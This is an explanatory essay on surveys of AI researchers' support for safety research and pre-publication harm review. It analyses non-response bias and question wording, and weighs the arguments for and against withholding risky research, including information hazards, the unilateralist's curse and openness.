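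One statement in Michael and colleagues' survey was that researchers act unethically if they create an easily misused system and release it to the public. This is related to pre-publication review, but agreeing with it doesn't imply supporting review. One researcher may condemn the release of an obviously dangerous system and still see no need to discuss papers routinely, while another may support such discussions because most cases are less obvious. The statement also combines building a system with releasing it, so agreement doesn't show whether a respondent objects to the research itself or would accept it if the system stayed private.

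A question about anonymous peer review gives better evidence about whether researchers accept limits on sharing. At many conferences, reviewers don't know who wrote the papers they judge, but a preprint can reveal the author. ACL conferences had stricter anonymity rules than NeurIPS or ICML. Michael and colleagues asked whether anonymity is "valuable enough to warrant restrictions on the dissemination of research" while it is under review, and 63% of those who took a side agreed.

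So most of these researchers would accept some delay or restriction to make reviewing fair, which makes it less plausible that the field rejects every limit on immediate publication on principle. But a researcher could reasonably accept the restriction for anonymity and still reject harm review. The anonymity restriction is temporary and applies to everyone under the same fixed rule, whereas harm review would depend on someone's judgement of a particular paper and could lead to that paper being withheld permanently.

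Support for the anonymity rules was also greater than researchers realised. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree, and the average guess was about 51%. The rules had caused intense debate on Twitter, and the team suggests that people may have been thinking disproportionately of the critics. Researchers might similarly misjudge support for harm review, particularly if they know their colleagues' opinions mainly from online arguments.

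### No trend since 2019

No survey from 2020 to 2026 appears to have repeated the 2019 question about pre-publication review with AI researchers, so it is unclear whether support has risen or fallen. The 98% from 2023 can't be compared with the 2019 result because the people, institutions and wording were all different.

*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a more recent survey about a different kind of openness, whether conferences should make peer reviews and rejected submissions public. Respondents favoured openness but worried about resubmission bias, in which reviewers judge a paper more harshly because they know another conference rejected it. This kind of openness concerns how conferences judge papers, so someone who supports it could still want the authors' institution to check a paper for harm before submission.

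A rise in support for safety research in the ESPAI results would not show that support for review has risen too. In the 2019 regressions, researchers who wanted more priority for safety were more likely to support review, but that link may not be causal and may have changed since. Even if it were causal and stable, a rise of 0.1 points in the average answer on safety would raise the average score for review by only about 0.03 points. Events since 2019 could easily have had a larger influence in either direction. For example, some researchers may see more need for review because AI systems have become more powerful, while others may have concluded that companies already withhold too much.

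## How far the survey results can be relied on

The majorities for safety research (about 70%) and for pre-publication review (59%) are majorities of the researchers who answered, and most people invited did not answer. Zhang and colleagues heard from 17% of the people they contacted in 2019. Grace and colleagues report response rates for ESPAI of 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. The rate fell to 10% in 2024. That year, AI Impacts received 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Katja Grace defends ESPAI's methods against its critics.

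### What a low response rate can do

Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. For example, if half of 1,000 researchers want more safety research and 15% of each half answer, the survey team hears from 75 supporters and 75 others and correctly reports 50% support. If 20% of the supporters and 10% of the others answer, the response rate is still 15%, but the team hears from 100 supporters and 50 others and reports 67% support. Readers therefore can't tell from the response rate alone whether a result is biased.

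A survey's response rate limits how wrong its result can be. If 15% of researchers answer and 70% of those are in favour, the true share could in principle be as low as about 10%, if everyone who didn't answer disagreed, or as high as about 95%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much depends on the researchers who didn't answer.

Grace and colleagues argue that their response rate was normal for a large survey of experts. They cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of the team's effort, but it doesn't make the results more accurate, since other surveys with low response rates may be biased too.

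### How much bias would remove the majorities

Suppose supporters were *r* times as likely to answer as everyone else. An observed share *p* then corresponds to a true share of

*p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*))

If supporters of safety research were *r* times as likely to answer the survey as other researchers, each answer from the others stands for *r* times as many people as a supporter's answer and should get *r* times the weight. With *r* = 2, the observed 70% support would correspond to 0.70 / (0.70 + 2 × 0.30), or 54%.

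| How likely supporters were to answer, compared with everyone else (*r*) | True support for more safety research (70% observed) | True support for review (59% observed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 74% | 64% |
| Equally likely | 70% | 59% |
| 1.2 times | 66% | 55% |
| 1.5 times | 61% | 49% |
| 2 times | 54% | 42% |
| 3 times | 44% | 32% |

The majority for safety research would disappear if its supporters were about 2.3 times as likely to respond as everyone else, and the majority for review would disappear if its supporters were about 1.4 times as likely. At ESPAI's 2023 response rate, the first ratio means that 21% of supporters and 9% of everyone else responded. In the 2019 survey, the second ratio means 20% and 14%, a difference that would be easy to overlook.

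These values of *r* are thresholds, not estimates. Nobody has measured how likely supporters were to answer. They may have been less likely to answer than others, in which case the surveys understate support.

The result for review is also less precise than the size of the 2019 survey suggests, because only 373 of the 524 respondents answered that question. This widens the margin of error from about four points to about five. If support were at the low end of that margin, an *r* of 1.2 would be enough to remove the majority. But 24 of the 373 answered "I don't know" and count here as non-supporters. Those who agreed would still outnumber those who disagreed until *r* reached about 1.8.

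The rise in support for safety research between 2016 and 2022 is harder to dismiss. A constant bias would distort both results similarly, so it couldn't produce a twenty-point rise by itself. If true support had stayed the same, supporters' likelihood of answering relative to other researchers would have had to more than double in six years. By Grace and colleagues' figures, only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance could account for at most about nine points of the change.

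### Criticisms of ESPAI, and the replies

Grace (2024) presented the 2023 ESPAI results on an online forum in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, where a commenter using the name lilly objected to the response rate. The commenter argued that many AI researchers aren't very worried about AI's risks, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. The commenter added that *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, asks for response rates above 60%. If 60% of researchers had answered ESPAI and 70% of those had wanted more safety research, the share among all researchers would be between 42% and 82%, whatever the others thought.

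Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the size of the bias matters more than whether it could exist. He thought a threefold difference in willingness to answer was implausible and said that even a twofold one would surprise him. The biggest differences he saw, between groups such as academics and company researchers or junior and senior authors, were about 1.5 to 1. He expected any difference related to opinions about risk to be about that size.

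Christiano's figure is an informed guess, which he made about estimates of catastrophe in ESPAI. Applying it to the two majorities here reduces support to 61% for more safety research and 49% for review. The figure may be too high for the question about review. Zhang and colleagues' questionnaire also covered forecasts of AI progress and researchers' immigration preferences, so few people would have decided whether to take part because of their opinion on publishing. Even so, any bias that Christiano thought likely would still leave a majority for safety research, but might not leave one for review.

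AI Impacts has tried to prevent such a bias by revealing little in its invitations. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so recipients who doubted that AI was dangerous had no obvious reason to decline. But it did include the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of publicity. In 2022, Grace tried several combinations of logos and affiliations, including one of an institute known for its concern about AI risk, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, because she also changed other parts of the invitation.

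Payment gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their opinions. AI Impacts offered respondents $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. In a small trial in 2023, people offered the money responded at a substantially higher rate than people who weren't. Offering more may not raise the response rate further. Grace told a commenter that offering $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered it, which the commenter found hard to believe.

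In 2023, 95% of respondents reached the end of the questionnaire, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Some critics suspected that many did, leaving mainly worried people to finish. Another 492 people opened the questionnaire and left without answering anything. If all of them had opposed giving safety research more priority, support among everyone who opened it would still have been about 59%. A bias large enough to remove the majority would therefore have to come mostly from people who never opened the questionnaire.

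Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey. If everyone who stopped early had opposed giving safety research more priority, support that year would fall from 69% to about 50%. That assumption is extreme, and the 2023 survey produced almost the same result with very few dropouts. Still, the higher dropout rate in 2022 is a reason to trust the 2023 figure more.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, the same as for all respondents. This is good evidence that the 5% median is not due to people already absorbed in the subject. The same may not hold for support for safety research, because someone who has hardly thought about AI risk might estimate the chance of extinction at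 5% and still answer "about the same" when asked how much to prioritize that research.

A rough calculation partly fills this gap. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had given these social effects "a great deal" of thought. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, leaving them out would reduce support only from 70% to about 67%. Enthusiasts therefore can't explain the majority on their own, although people with a milder interest might also have been more willing to answer. The same calculation is less reassuring for review. If the 15% who called themselves very familiar with safety research in 2019 all supported review, support among everyone else would be about 52%.

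Critics have also wondered whether the ESPAI team wanted results that would please Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI safety and gave money for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace replies that money for such surveys was easy to find, and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. Open Philanthropy also helped fund the 2019 survey. Researchers can check the ESPAI results because the team has published anonymised data and the full questionnaire, but the individual answers to the 2019 survey remain private.

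Grace acknowledges that some bias probably remains. She suggests offering a group of invited researchers much more than $50 and using the results to estimate the bias. If the higher payment brought in many more respondents and about 70% of them also supported safety research, the original figure would look reliable. If support among the extra respondents was much lower, the surveyors could estimate what those who still hadn't responded might think.

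### Who answered in 2019

Zhang and colleagues looked up public information about their respondents and a random sample of 446 people who had not responded.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Worked in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Worked in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Were studying for a doctorate | 33% | 20% |
| Average h-index | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Were men | 91% | 89% |

The shares for academia and industry can add up to more than 100% because some people work in both. The h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it. Someone with an index of 15 has 15 papers with at least 15 citations each. Respondents were more often students and academics than non-respondents were, and tended to have less established records. When Zhang and colleagues considered all the characteristics together, working in academia and having a lower h-index still predicted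 a response, but being a doctoral student no longer did. They concluded that the level of bias was not worrying.

For the characteristics in the table, that conclusion seems right. Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. Academics would have to be about 75 points more favourable to review than other researchers for this difference alone to lower support from 59% among respondents to 50% among non-respondents. Gender matters even less. Men rated the priority of safety research about half a point lower on the five-level scale than other respondents did, but the share of men was almost the same among respondents and non-respondents.

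This kind of check can't detect differences in attitude between people with similar careers. Of two doctoral students at the same university, the one who enjoys arguing about the ethics of AI may be more likely to spend 17 minutes on a questionnaire about it. If the other student didn't respond, Zhang and colleagues could look up where she worked and how many citations she had, but not whether she would have supported review.

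### Questions that are easy to agree with

The wording of the questions would limit what the results show even if every researcher had answered. The ESPAI question on safety research doesn't mention any trade-off, and "safety research" covers many kinds of work.

Researchers readily call things important when they don't have to choose between them. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 challenges carefully, including surveillance, biased hiring systems and the safety of driverless cars. Respondents gave almost every challenge an average of about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Only the risks of competition between the US and China scored much lower, at 1.8. These scores would be of little help to a government that could tackle only three of the challenges and had to choose which.

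Still, respondents don't agree with every survey statement. In ESPAI, they split almost evenly over the pace of AI progress and did not generally rate alignment as more valuable to work on than other problems. In 2019, about a third rejected pre-publication review. If a habit of agreeing explained the support for safety research, it should have produced clearer majorities on these questions too.

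The question about review was stricter than the one about safety research, because Zhang and colleagues reminded respondents of the cost and the chance that authors would have to withhold part of their work. The 59% support for review is therefore lower than the 70% for safety research and more vulnerable to non-response bias, but it is better evidence of what respondents were willing to accept.

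Small changes in wording can greatly change researchers' answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the 2024 ESPAI, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098, according to Portfolio. Grace and colleagues couldn't explain a comparable gap in 2023, which surprised them because the two milestones are so similar.

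AI Impacts has tested the safety question less thoroughly, by adding one example to the definition. A more demanding test would ask a random half of respondents whether safety research should have more priority "even if this means fewer people working on new capabilities". If support in that half stayed near 70%, the current figure would reflect a real preference about how researchers should use their time. If it fell to 45%, that would indicate that many of those who now answer "more" want extra safety research only if it doesn't reduce other work.

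### Who is missing

The surveys can only include people who publish at the sampled venues. This matters most for frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems. Portfolio reports that the 2024 ESPAI team thinks these companies' researchers are probably under-represented, because the companies have published less and less at the six venues. Company researchers who do publish there are also harder to reach. In 2023, people working in industry were 61% as common among ESPAI's respondents as among a sample of non-respondents.

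Researchers at frontier companies are probably too few to change the overall percentages much. If they made up a tenth of the field, none of them had answered the 2024 survey, and only 30% of them wanted more safety research, support across the whole field would be 68% instead of 72%. But the survey percentages count every author equally, and these researchers have far more influence than most over which systems are released and what their companies publish. A policy that 70% of conference authors support could still fail if the staff of five companies reject it.

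It isn't clear which way their opinions would differ. They may be more worried than other researchers because they see new systems first, or less worried because they chose to build them.

The surveys also leave out engineers who turn research into products and rarely publish, a limit Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many optimists, because people who expect good things from a technology are more likely to make a career of it. If so, AI researchers may want less safety research than equally well-informed people in other fields do.

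### Words and conduct

People who favour something in a survey don't always act on it. In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research, but only 15% called themselves very familiar with it. So at least half wanted more priority for research that they weren't very familiar with. This needn't be hypocrisy, since a specialist in medical imaging can think that society needs more safety research and that other people would do it better.

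The share of AI papers that deal with safety depends heavily on how safety is defined, so it isn't necessarily a better guide than the surveys to what researchers want. The imaginary paper on recognising images in snow, for instance, would probably count under only one of the two survey teams' definitions. If the share is low, researchers might not care about safety, or they might want to work on it but lack grants, jobs or supervisors. A low share is also a good reason to answer "more", since the question is about priority relative to the current level.

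Company spending on safety reflects the priorities of managers more than those of researchers, who seldom set the budget. It can also appear to rise or fall depending on the measure. If a company raises its safety spending from $10 million to $30 million while its whole research budget grows from $200 million to $1 billion, safety spending triples but falls from 5% to 3% of the budget. A researcher there could reasonably welcome the increase and still say that safety deserves more priority.

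In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 75% of respondents who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons said they would avoid such work themselves if their organisation took it up, and 61% said they would sign a petition. The year before, about 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company was developing image analysis for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. So at least some people in the industry do act on such views, even at some personal risk. However, that protest concerned a known military use, whereas a reviewer of an ordinary paper would have to imagine the harm.

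In a more recent example, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, which ESPAI covers poorly, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Signing a letter about one's own industry takes more commitment than answering an anonymous questionnaire, and there are too many signatories to dismiss as a few dissidents. But a letter has no response rate. The signatories would be a large minority of 5,000 employees but a tiny one of 100,000, and it is impossible to tell from the signatures how many of the others disagreed, feared for their jobs or never saw the text. Not all employees of AI companies are researchers, and a researcher's views on reviewing papers for harm can't be inferred from their signature on a letter about pace. ESPAI's respondents were far more divided over the speed of AI progress than over safety research.

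## The case for and the case against review before publication

The 2019 GovAI survey measured how many researchers supported pre-publication review, but its question was multiple-choice, so they could not give their reasons. Others were already arguing about it in print. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared as a blog post in 2018, urged peer reviewers in computing to insist that authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Hagendorff suggested that journal editors help assess the risks of machine-learning papers. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) was based on two years of meetings and advised individual researchers, heads of research, and conferences and journals.

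These proposals place review at different points, and not all of them match the survey's version, which is a discussion within the institution before release. Most of the arguments apply to any kind of review, but some favour one kind over another.

### Harm that nobody can take back

Authors can retract a paper, but they can't retrieve the copies that other people have made. The same is true of software. Hagendorff describes DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of women into fake nude pictures. Its developers stopped selling it shortly after its release, yet people could still use it on various websites.

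When reviewers are unsure, a short delay keeps both options open, because withholding work is easier to reverse than publishing it. The voice-cloning team described earlier could wait a month and still publish if it found no reason for concern, but if it published at once and fraudsters adopted the method, the team could no longer withhold it.

The argument is weaker when the delay is long. Patients who have lost their voices permanently lose the years they spend without the method, and a doctoral student permanently loses the credit if a rival publishes first. DeepNude was also a finished product that anyone could use, and few papers are as easy to misuse.

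### Who gains and who pays

A paper benefits its authors' careers, but much of any harm it causes falls on other people. Hagendorff asks whether the reputation gained by publishing is worth the risk of others "weaponizing those insights". He adds that careers in science depend on long publication lists, so a researcher who withholds work hurts their own career.

Hecht and colleagues give the example of a proposal for robots that care for older people at home. The applicants would probably promise cheaper care and fewer repetitive tasks, but leave out the jobs of the more than one million people who do this work in the United States. Those workers' taxes might even help pay for the research. Hecht and colleagues compare researchers who describe only benefits to doctors who write about a treatment without mentioning its side effects.

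But authors don't receive most of the benefits of useful research either. The voice-cloning team, for example, would never meet most of the patients it helped. A review that counted only harms would therefore replace one bias with another, which is why Hecht and colleagues ask for an account of both harms and benefits.

The mismatch between who gains from publishing and who is harmed is also a weak argument for the kind of review in the 2019 survey, because the lead and senior authors hold the discussion and have the most to gain from publishing. If self-interest is the problem, the remedy is to include someone who doesn't share it. The Partnership on AI recommends that conferences and journals set up a separate review, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that appear to carry serious risks.

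### A short discussion with several possible outcomes

Supporters also argue that review is a small burden and rarely has to prevent publication. Hagendorff cites the researchers behind Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players. They published an outline but withheld the full code to avoid harming the poker community and online poker companies. The Partnership on AI lists similar compromises, such as cutting dangerous passages, releasing work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

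Authors can sometimes reduce a harm without withholding anything. Hecht and colleagues imagine a researcher developing a new system for crowdwork, in which people do small online tasks for pay that is often very low. She could design the system to discourage low pay, check that it would still be useful if workers earned more, and argue in the paper for minimum-wage laws that cover crowdworkers.

An hour's discussion is short compared with the months that go into a paper, but the total across many papers can be large. If four people discussed each of 10,000 papers a year for an hour, review would take 40,000 person-hours, or about 22 working years of 1,800 hours each. Review as the survey defined it would take much less time, since it covered only work with some chance of adverse impacts. The Partnership on AI still lists the demands on the time of researchers and overstretched peer reviewers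 among the main drawbacks of its own proposals.

It also warns that review can give a false sense of security. Authors who have spent an hour reviewing the voice-cloning paper may believe they have thought of everything when they have missed the most serious misuse. It therefore recommends repeated discussion as a project develops, which is more useful than a single meeting but takes more time.

### How far biology and computer security are a guide

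Biology and computer security show that a field can restrict some publications and continue to thrive. In biology, specialist organisations sort microorganisms by risk. The United States also has a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises on research that someone could turn into a biological threat. According to the Partnership on AI, the US set up the board because of the September 11 and anthrax attacks of 2001. The Partnership suggests that AI researchers consider a similar body without waiting for a disaster in their field.

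The board's record is only partly encouraging. In a controversy over H5N1 bird flu research, it recommended cutting parts of the work but changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so it remained unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

Responsible disclosure in computer security is a closer parallel, since it also deals with software. Hagendorff notes that this practice is difficult to copy because some misuses of machine learning may have no "patches" to wait for. He concludes that in such cases researchers should avoid doing or publishing certain work. A critic could conclude instead that delaying publication is pointless if no fix is coming.

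The usefulness of review before publication probably varies from paper to paper. A warning before a voice-cloning paper comes out would be useful to a bank that accepts customers' voices as proof of identity, because the bank could switch to another method within months, but nobody could repair the public's trust in recorded speech in a similar way.

### Information hazards

Reviewers also need to know which part of a paper is dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, was writing about knowledge in general. Three of his categories apply directly to research papers:

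- **Data hazard:** specific details create the risk, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the voice-cloning project, this would be the trained model.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is enough for a capable person, who can work out the details. Even proof that something is possible may help, such as the news that five seconds of speech are enough to copy a voice.
- **Attention hazard:** someone points out an especially effective option among many, even though the information was already public. A list of the frauds most likely to succeed with a cloned voice would do this.

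Partial publication therefore has limits. Withholding the trained model deals with the data hazard, but the paper's title alone might convey the idea. To prevent that, the team would have to withhold the whole result, which is a much greater sacrifice.

Attention hazards also create a problem for Hecht and colleagues' proposal that authors discuss harmful uses in their papers, because a thorough discussion could serve as instructions for criminals. The Partnership on AI acknowledges this risk and suggests that authors write the full discussion for reviewers but cut sensitive parts before publication.

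Secrecy can also attract attention. "Clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire," Bostrom writes, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable. He cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which he calls rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This favours private discussion before release over a public dispute afterwards. It also gives teams a reason not to announce what they have withheld, although outsiders then can't judge the decision.

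Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways information can cause harm. He left aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Reviewers could therefore use his list to decide what to look for, but not how often to stop a paper, so supporters of review can't simply cite him as support for their position.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several research groups can each release a dangerous result, one of them may do so even if all are careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that when any one of several people can take a step alone, and each acts on their own judgement of the common good, someone will take the step more often than is best for everyone. The research group that publishes tends to be the one that most underestimates the danger.

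*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions. Even if the bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest estimate wins and is likely to be too high, so the winner may pay too much.

Suppose ten research groups independently obtain the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and publishing it. Each group has a 90% chance of getting the decision right. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance that at least one group publishes is therefore

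1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

With two groups the chance would be 19%, and with five it would be 41%. The risk grows because more groups can make the mistake, not because any group is reckless.

Careful review at a single institution barely changes the outcome, as the same calculation shows for several arrangements:

| What the ten groups do | Chance that someone publishes the harmful result |
|---|---|
| Each relies on its own judgement | 65% |
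| One group never makes a mistake, and the other nine carry on as before | 61% |
| All ten halve their chance of a mistake, from 10% to 5% | 40% |
| Nobody publishes unless at least six of the ten judge the result safe | under 0.02% |

A university that introduced a perfect review would reduce the danger by only four percentage points, and it could reasonably ask why its researchers should give up credit for so little. If all ten groups adopted an ordinary review that caught half their mistakes, the danger would fall by 25 points. This is the best reason for a norm across the field. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the paper, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. An entry on the EA Forum (2022), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists ways to apply it: deciding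 as a group, talking to the others before acting, or deferring to their beliefs.

The groups have to choose their shared rule carefully. If any one group could veto publication, the unilateralist's curse would work in reverse. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmless result dangerous, at least one of ten would block it 65% of the time. Under the six-out-of-ten rule, they would block it only about once in 600 cases.

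These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. In practice, researchers read the same papers and may share the same blind spots. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would be 10% with or without a vote. The groups may also not know who else has the result, and asking around could spread the dangerous idea.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, raises a more basic objection, noting that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. That matters for science, where people who ignored a majority have sometimes been right. The concession doesn't refute the calculation, which concerns results that really are harmful, but it raises the question of how often most researchers would wrongly call a valuable result dangerous. If they often did, a vote would protect the public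 from some harm but also block good research.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Critics often say that withholding a result is useless because another group will publish it. Like the unilateralist's curse, this argument depends on the fact that many groups can act independently. Supporters of a shared norm conclude from the same fact that the groups should coordinate.

Hagendorff replies that discoveries aren't inevitable, and that one can say only that "others might do it with a certain likelihood". If a rival has a 60% chance of publishing within a year, holding back has a 40% chance of keeping the result private for that year. Even if the rival does publish, the delay may give potential victims some months to prepare.

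He also argues that good behaviour is contagious, so one group's restraint may encourage others. This is less convincing, because two of the three studies he cites concern the spread of solar panels and sustainable diets. A laboratory that holds back may lose the credit for a discovery to a rival, a risk that households installing solar panels do not face.

### Openness as a check and a defence

Researchers can't easily verify, correct or build on work they haven't seen. The Partnership on AI considers it responsible to publish most research as widely as possible, so that society benefits and others can find and reduce any harms. Hagendorff concedes that partial publication makes results harder to confirm or refute.

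Publishing research on a technology can also help protect people from it. In 2018 Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang published a study that used neural networks to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They acknowledged the threat to gay men and women, but argued that staying silent "could deprive individuals of the chance to take preventive measures" and leave lawmakers unable to respond. On this view, companies or governments might use the technique anyway, and secrecy would only keep its targets from finding out. Hagendorff thinks Kosinski and Wang's hope for a well-educated and tolerant society may be naive in the current political climate.

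A later study by John Leuner shows both the value of publication and a possible compromise. Leuner could repeat Kosinski and Wang's work because they had published it, and he confirmed their findings. He then withheld the source of his own photographs to limit misuse, which left others with less to work with in checking his result than he had in checking theirs.

Defenders can sometimes be told about a danger before everyone else. The voice-cloning team, for example, could warn banks a few months before publishing. But it can warn only the people it thinks of. An accountant at a small company might need the warning just as much, but would probably hear of the method only after publication. Early warning is therefore better used alongside openness than in place of it.

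### Secrecy and power

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, warn that less openness could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. A rule meant to keep tools from criminals could strengthen the companies that already have the most power, because a company that withholds a method from its competitors can still use it, while a university group that depends on published work cannot build on the method or examine its faults.

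Fear of misuse can also be a convenient excuse for withholding research for commercial reasons. The Partnership on AI notes that real concern is hard to distinguish from a wish to protect valuable technology. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 in 2019. In Whittlestone and Ovadya's summary, he thought the decision was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Hagendorff, who supports restrictions, agrees that scientists may withhold results as a marketing strategy.

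Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest well-established procedures, so that a laboratory can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. This could work if someone outside the laboratory can examine its reasons. The 2019 survey's definition doesn't provide for that, and an internal reviewer who suspects such an excuse may hesitate to accuse their employer. The Partnership on AI suggests, as a partial remedy, that authors disclose their funders and any changes a company made to the paper, but it admits that this rule would be difficult to enforce.

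Even without review before publication, AI research isn't completely open. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, few researchers always publish systems that others can run, and many leave out the data, model or code needed for a straightforward replication. Their reasons are often practical or commercial. Preventing harm would be another reason to leave things out, and perhaps a better one than some that researchers already have.

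People were still arguing about the balance in 2026, when *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* collected proposals on responsible openness, including one against "imposing higher expectations (ethical, responsible) on open than [on] closed models". The same concern applies to papers. If researchers must justify publishing a method but a company can put it into a product without doing so, review penalises the people who let others inspect their work.

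### Vague criteria and work that exposes harm

Reviewers have no agreed definition of dangerous AI research. The Partnership on AI says that people's judgements depend on their values, culture and tolerance of risk, and fears that reviewers could misjudge harmless or beneficial work and unfairly reject it. Researchers might also avoid fundamental questions and choose projects with obvious social benefits, even though many of today's advantages came from fundamental research with no obvious use.

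Vague criteria particularly threaten people who investigate harm. The Partnership offers a provisional list of features that should attract extra scrutiny, including the involvement of vulnerable communities or protected characteristics such as race. A study of whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with Black people would have that feature, and so would software designed to track an ethnic minority. The Partnership stresses that having these features doesn't in itself make research wrong. Still, a company that disliked the face-recognition study's findings could use the extra scrutiny to delay its publication.

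Papers about attacks raise a similar problem. If a team discovers how to make a driverless car misread a stop sign, other engineers need a description of the flaw to fix it, but that description may also help someone cause a crash. The Partnership looks for ways to let researchers warn others without giving away a ready-made attack. A general rule against dangerous research isn't enough for this, because each paper has to be judged individually.

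One reply is that scientists already accept subjective judgements. Peer reviewers often disagree about whether a paper is good enough, yet the system works. The Partnership also points to international human rights law as a shared standard for judging harm. These are reasonable answers for the clearest cases. But authors whose paper is mistakenly rejected for poor science can usually submit it elsewhere. If a field-wide rule restricted their paper as dangerous, they might have nowhere else to submit it, so reviewers would need clearer grounds.

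Hagendorff cites polls from outside machine learning in which most researchers disagreed that editors should reject a paper because reviewers doubted its social acceptability. Social acceptability is a broader and more political standard than a risk of fraud or injury, so the polls don't show opposition to all harm review. They do suggest that supporters of review would lose many researchers if the criteria extended to findings that people merely find offensive.

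### What review would cost small groups

A large company can employ specialists to review its research, but a student and her supervisor would have to do the work themselves or find someone willing to help. The Partnership on AI proposes a database of experts researchers could consult, but notes that reviewers usually work unpaid and that some of these experts may lack an institution to support them. It adds that researchers who are non-native speakers may find it hard to explain subtle ethical points in English.

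Delay is also riskier for people early in their careers. The Partnership reports that researchers may fear that a competitor will publish the same result first while reviewers consider their paper. That would hurt a student who needs one paper to graduate more than a professor with a hundred publications.

Hecht and colleagues concede that some authors would bear an unfair share of the burden while the field settled on its standards, and expect that they might be among them. They consider this burden small compared with the benefits. To limit it, they suggest that reviewers start with a generous interpretation and ask authors to discuss a harm only if it is reasonable to expect them to know about it. One possible test is whether the harm has already received significant media coverage. This test would be easy for a small group to apply but would miss any danger that journalists hadn't yet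 noticed.

Some researchers told the Partnership that the consequences of their work were outside their remit and that they should concentrate on scientific progress. This view reflects a sensible division of labour, since governments have legal powers and democratic mandates that scientists lack. The Partnership replies that researchers understand their own work best and can act earlier than anyone else. Hecht and colleagues add that authors already make claims about society when they promise benefits, so they can't call social effects irrelevant only when the effects are bad.

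### Positions in between

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of review while reducing its costs. Each deals with some objections better than others.

| Proposal | Objection it answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review only work above a risk threshold | Most research is harmless and shouldn't have to wait | Someone must first decide which work is risky |
| Review proposals instead of finished papers | Authors lose months of work if reviewers stop a paper | Reviewers know less about what the research will produce |
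| Give advice without a veto | Reviewers could suppress legitimate work | Determined authors can ignore the advice |

The Partnership on AI explores the idea of a threshold, suggesting that researchers could sort AI work into risk levels, much like the "biosafety levels" in biology. A technique would show signs of higher risk if it made an activity possible on a vastly larger scale or enabled someone to impersonate people. Voice cloning has the second feature and may have the first. A paper that slightly speeds up a general training method would probably have neither, so its authors could just cite an existing discussion of risks.

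Sorting papers by how much they contribute is less reliable. The Partnership generally wants researchers who make major advances to think harder about consequences, but acknowledges that a small improvement could be enough to bring a harmful technology into wide use. For instance, if cloned voices fooled almost nobody until one paper removed a slight metallic sound, that paper might matter more to fraudsters than the breakthrough it built on. Authors could also play down their contribution to escape review.

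Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that researchers could assess risk at the start of a project, which might threaten openness less. If researchers decide against a dangerous project, they have no finished result to withhold, and if they change its design, they may be able to publish everything. Hecht and colleagues would likewise be much stricter with grant proposals than with papers. They argue that researchers have no right to public money for work that is likely to hurt the public on balance.

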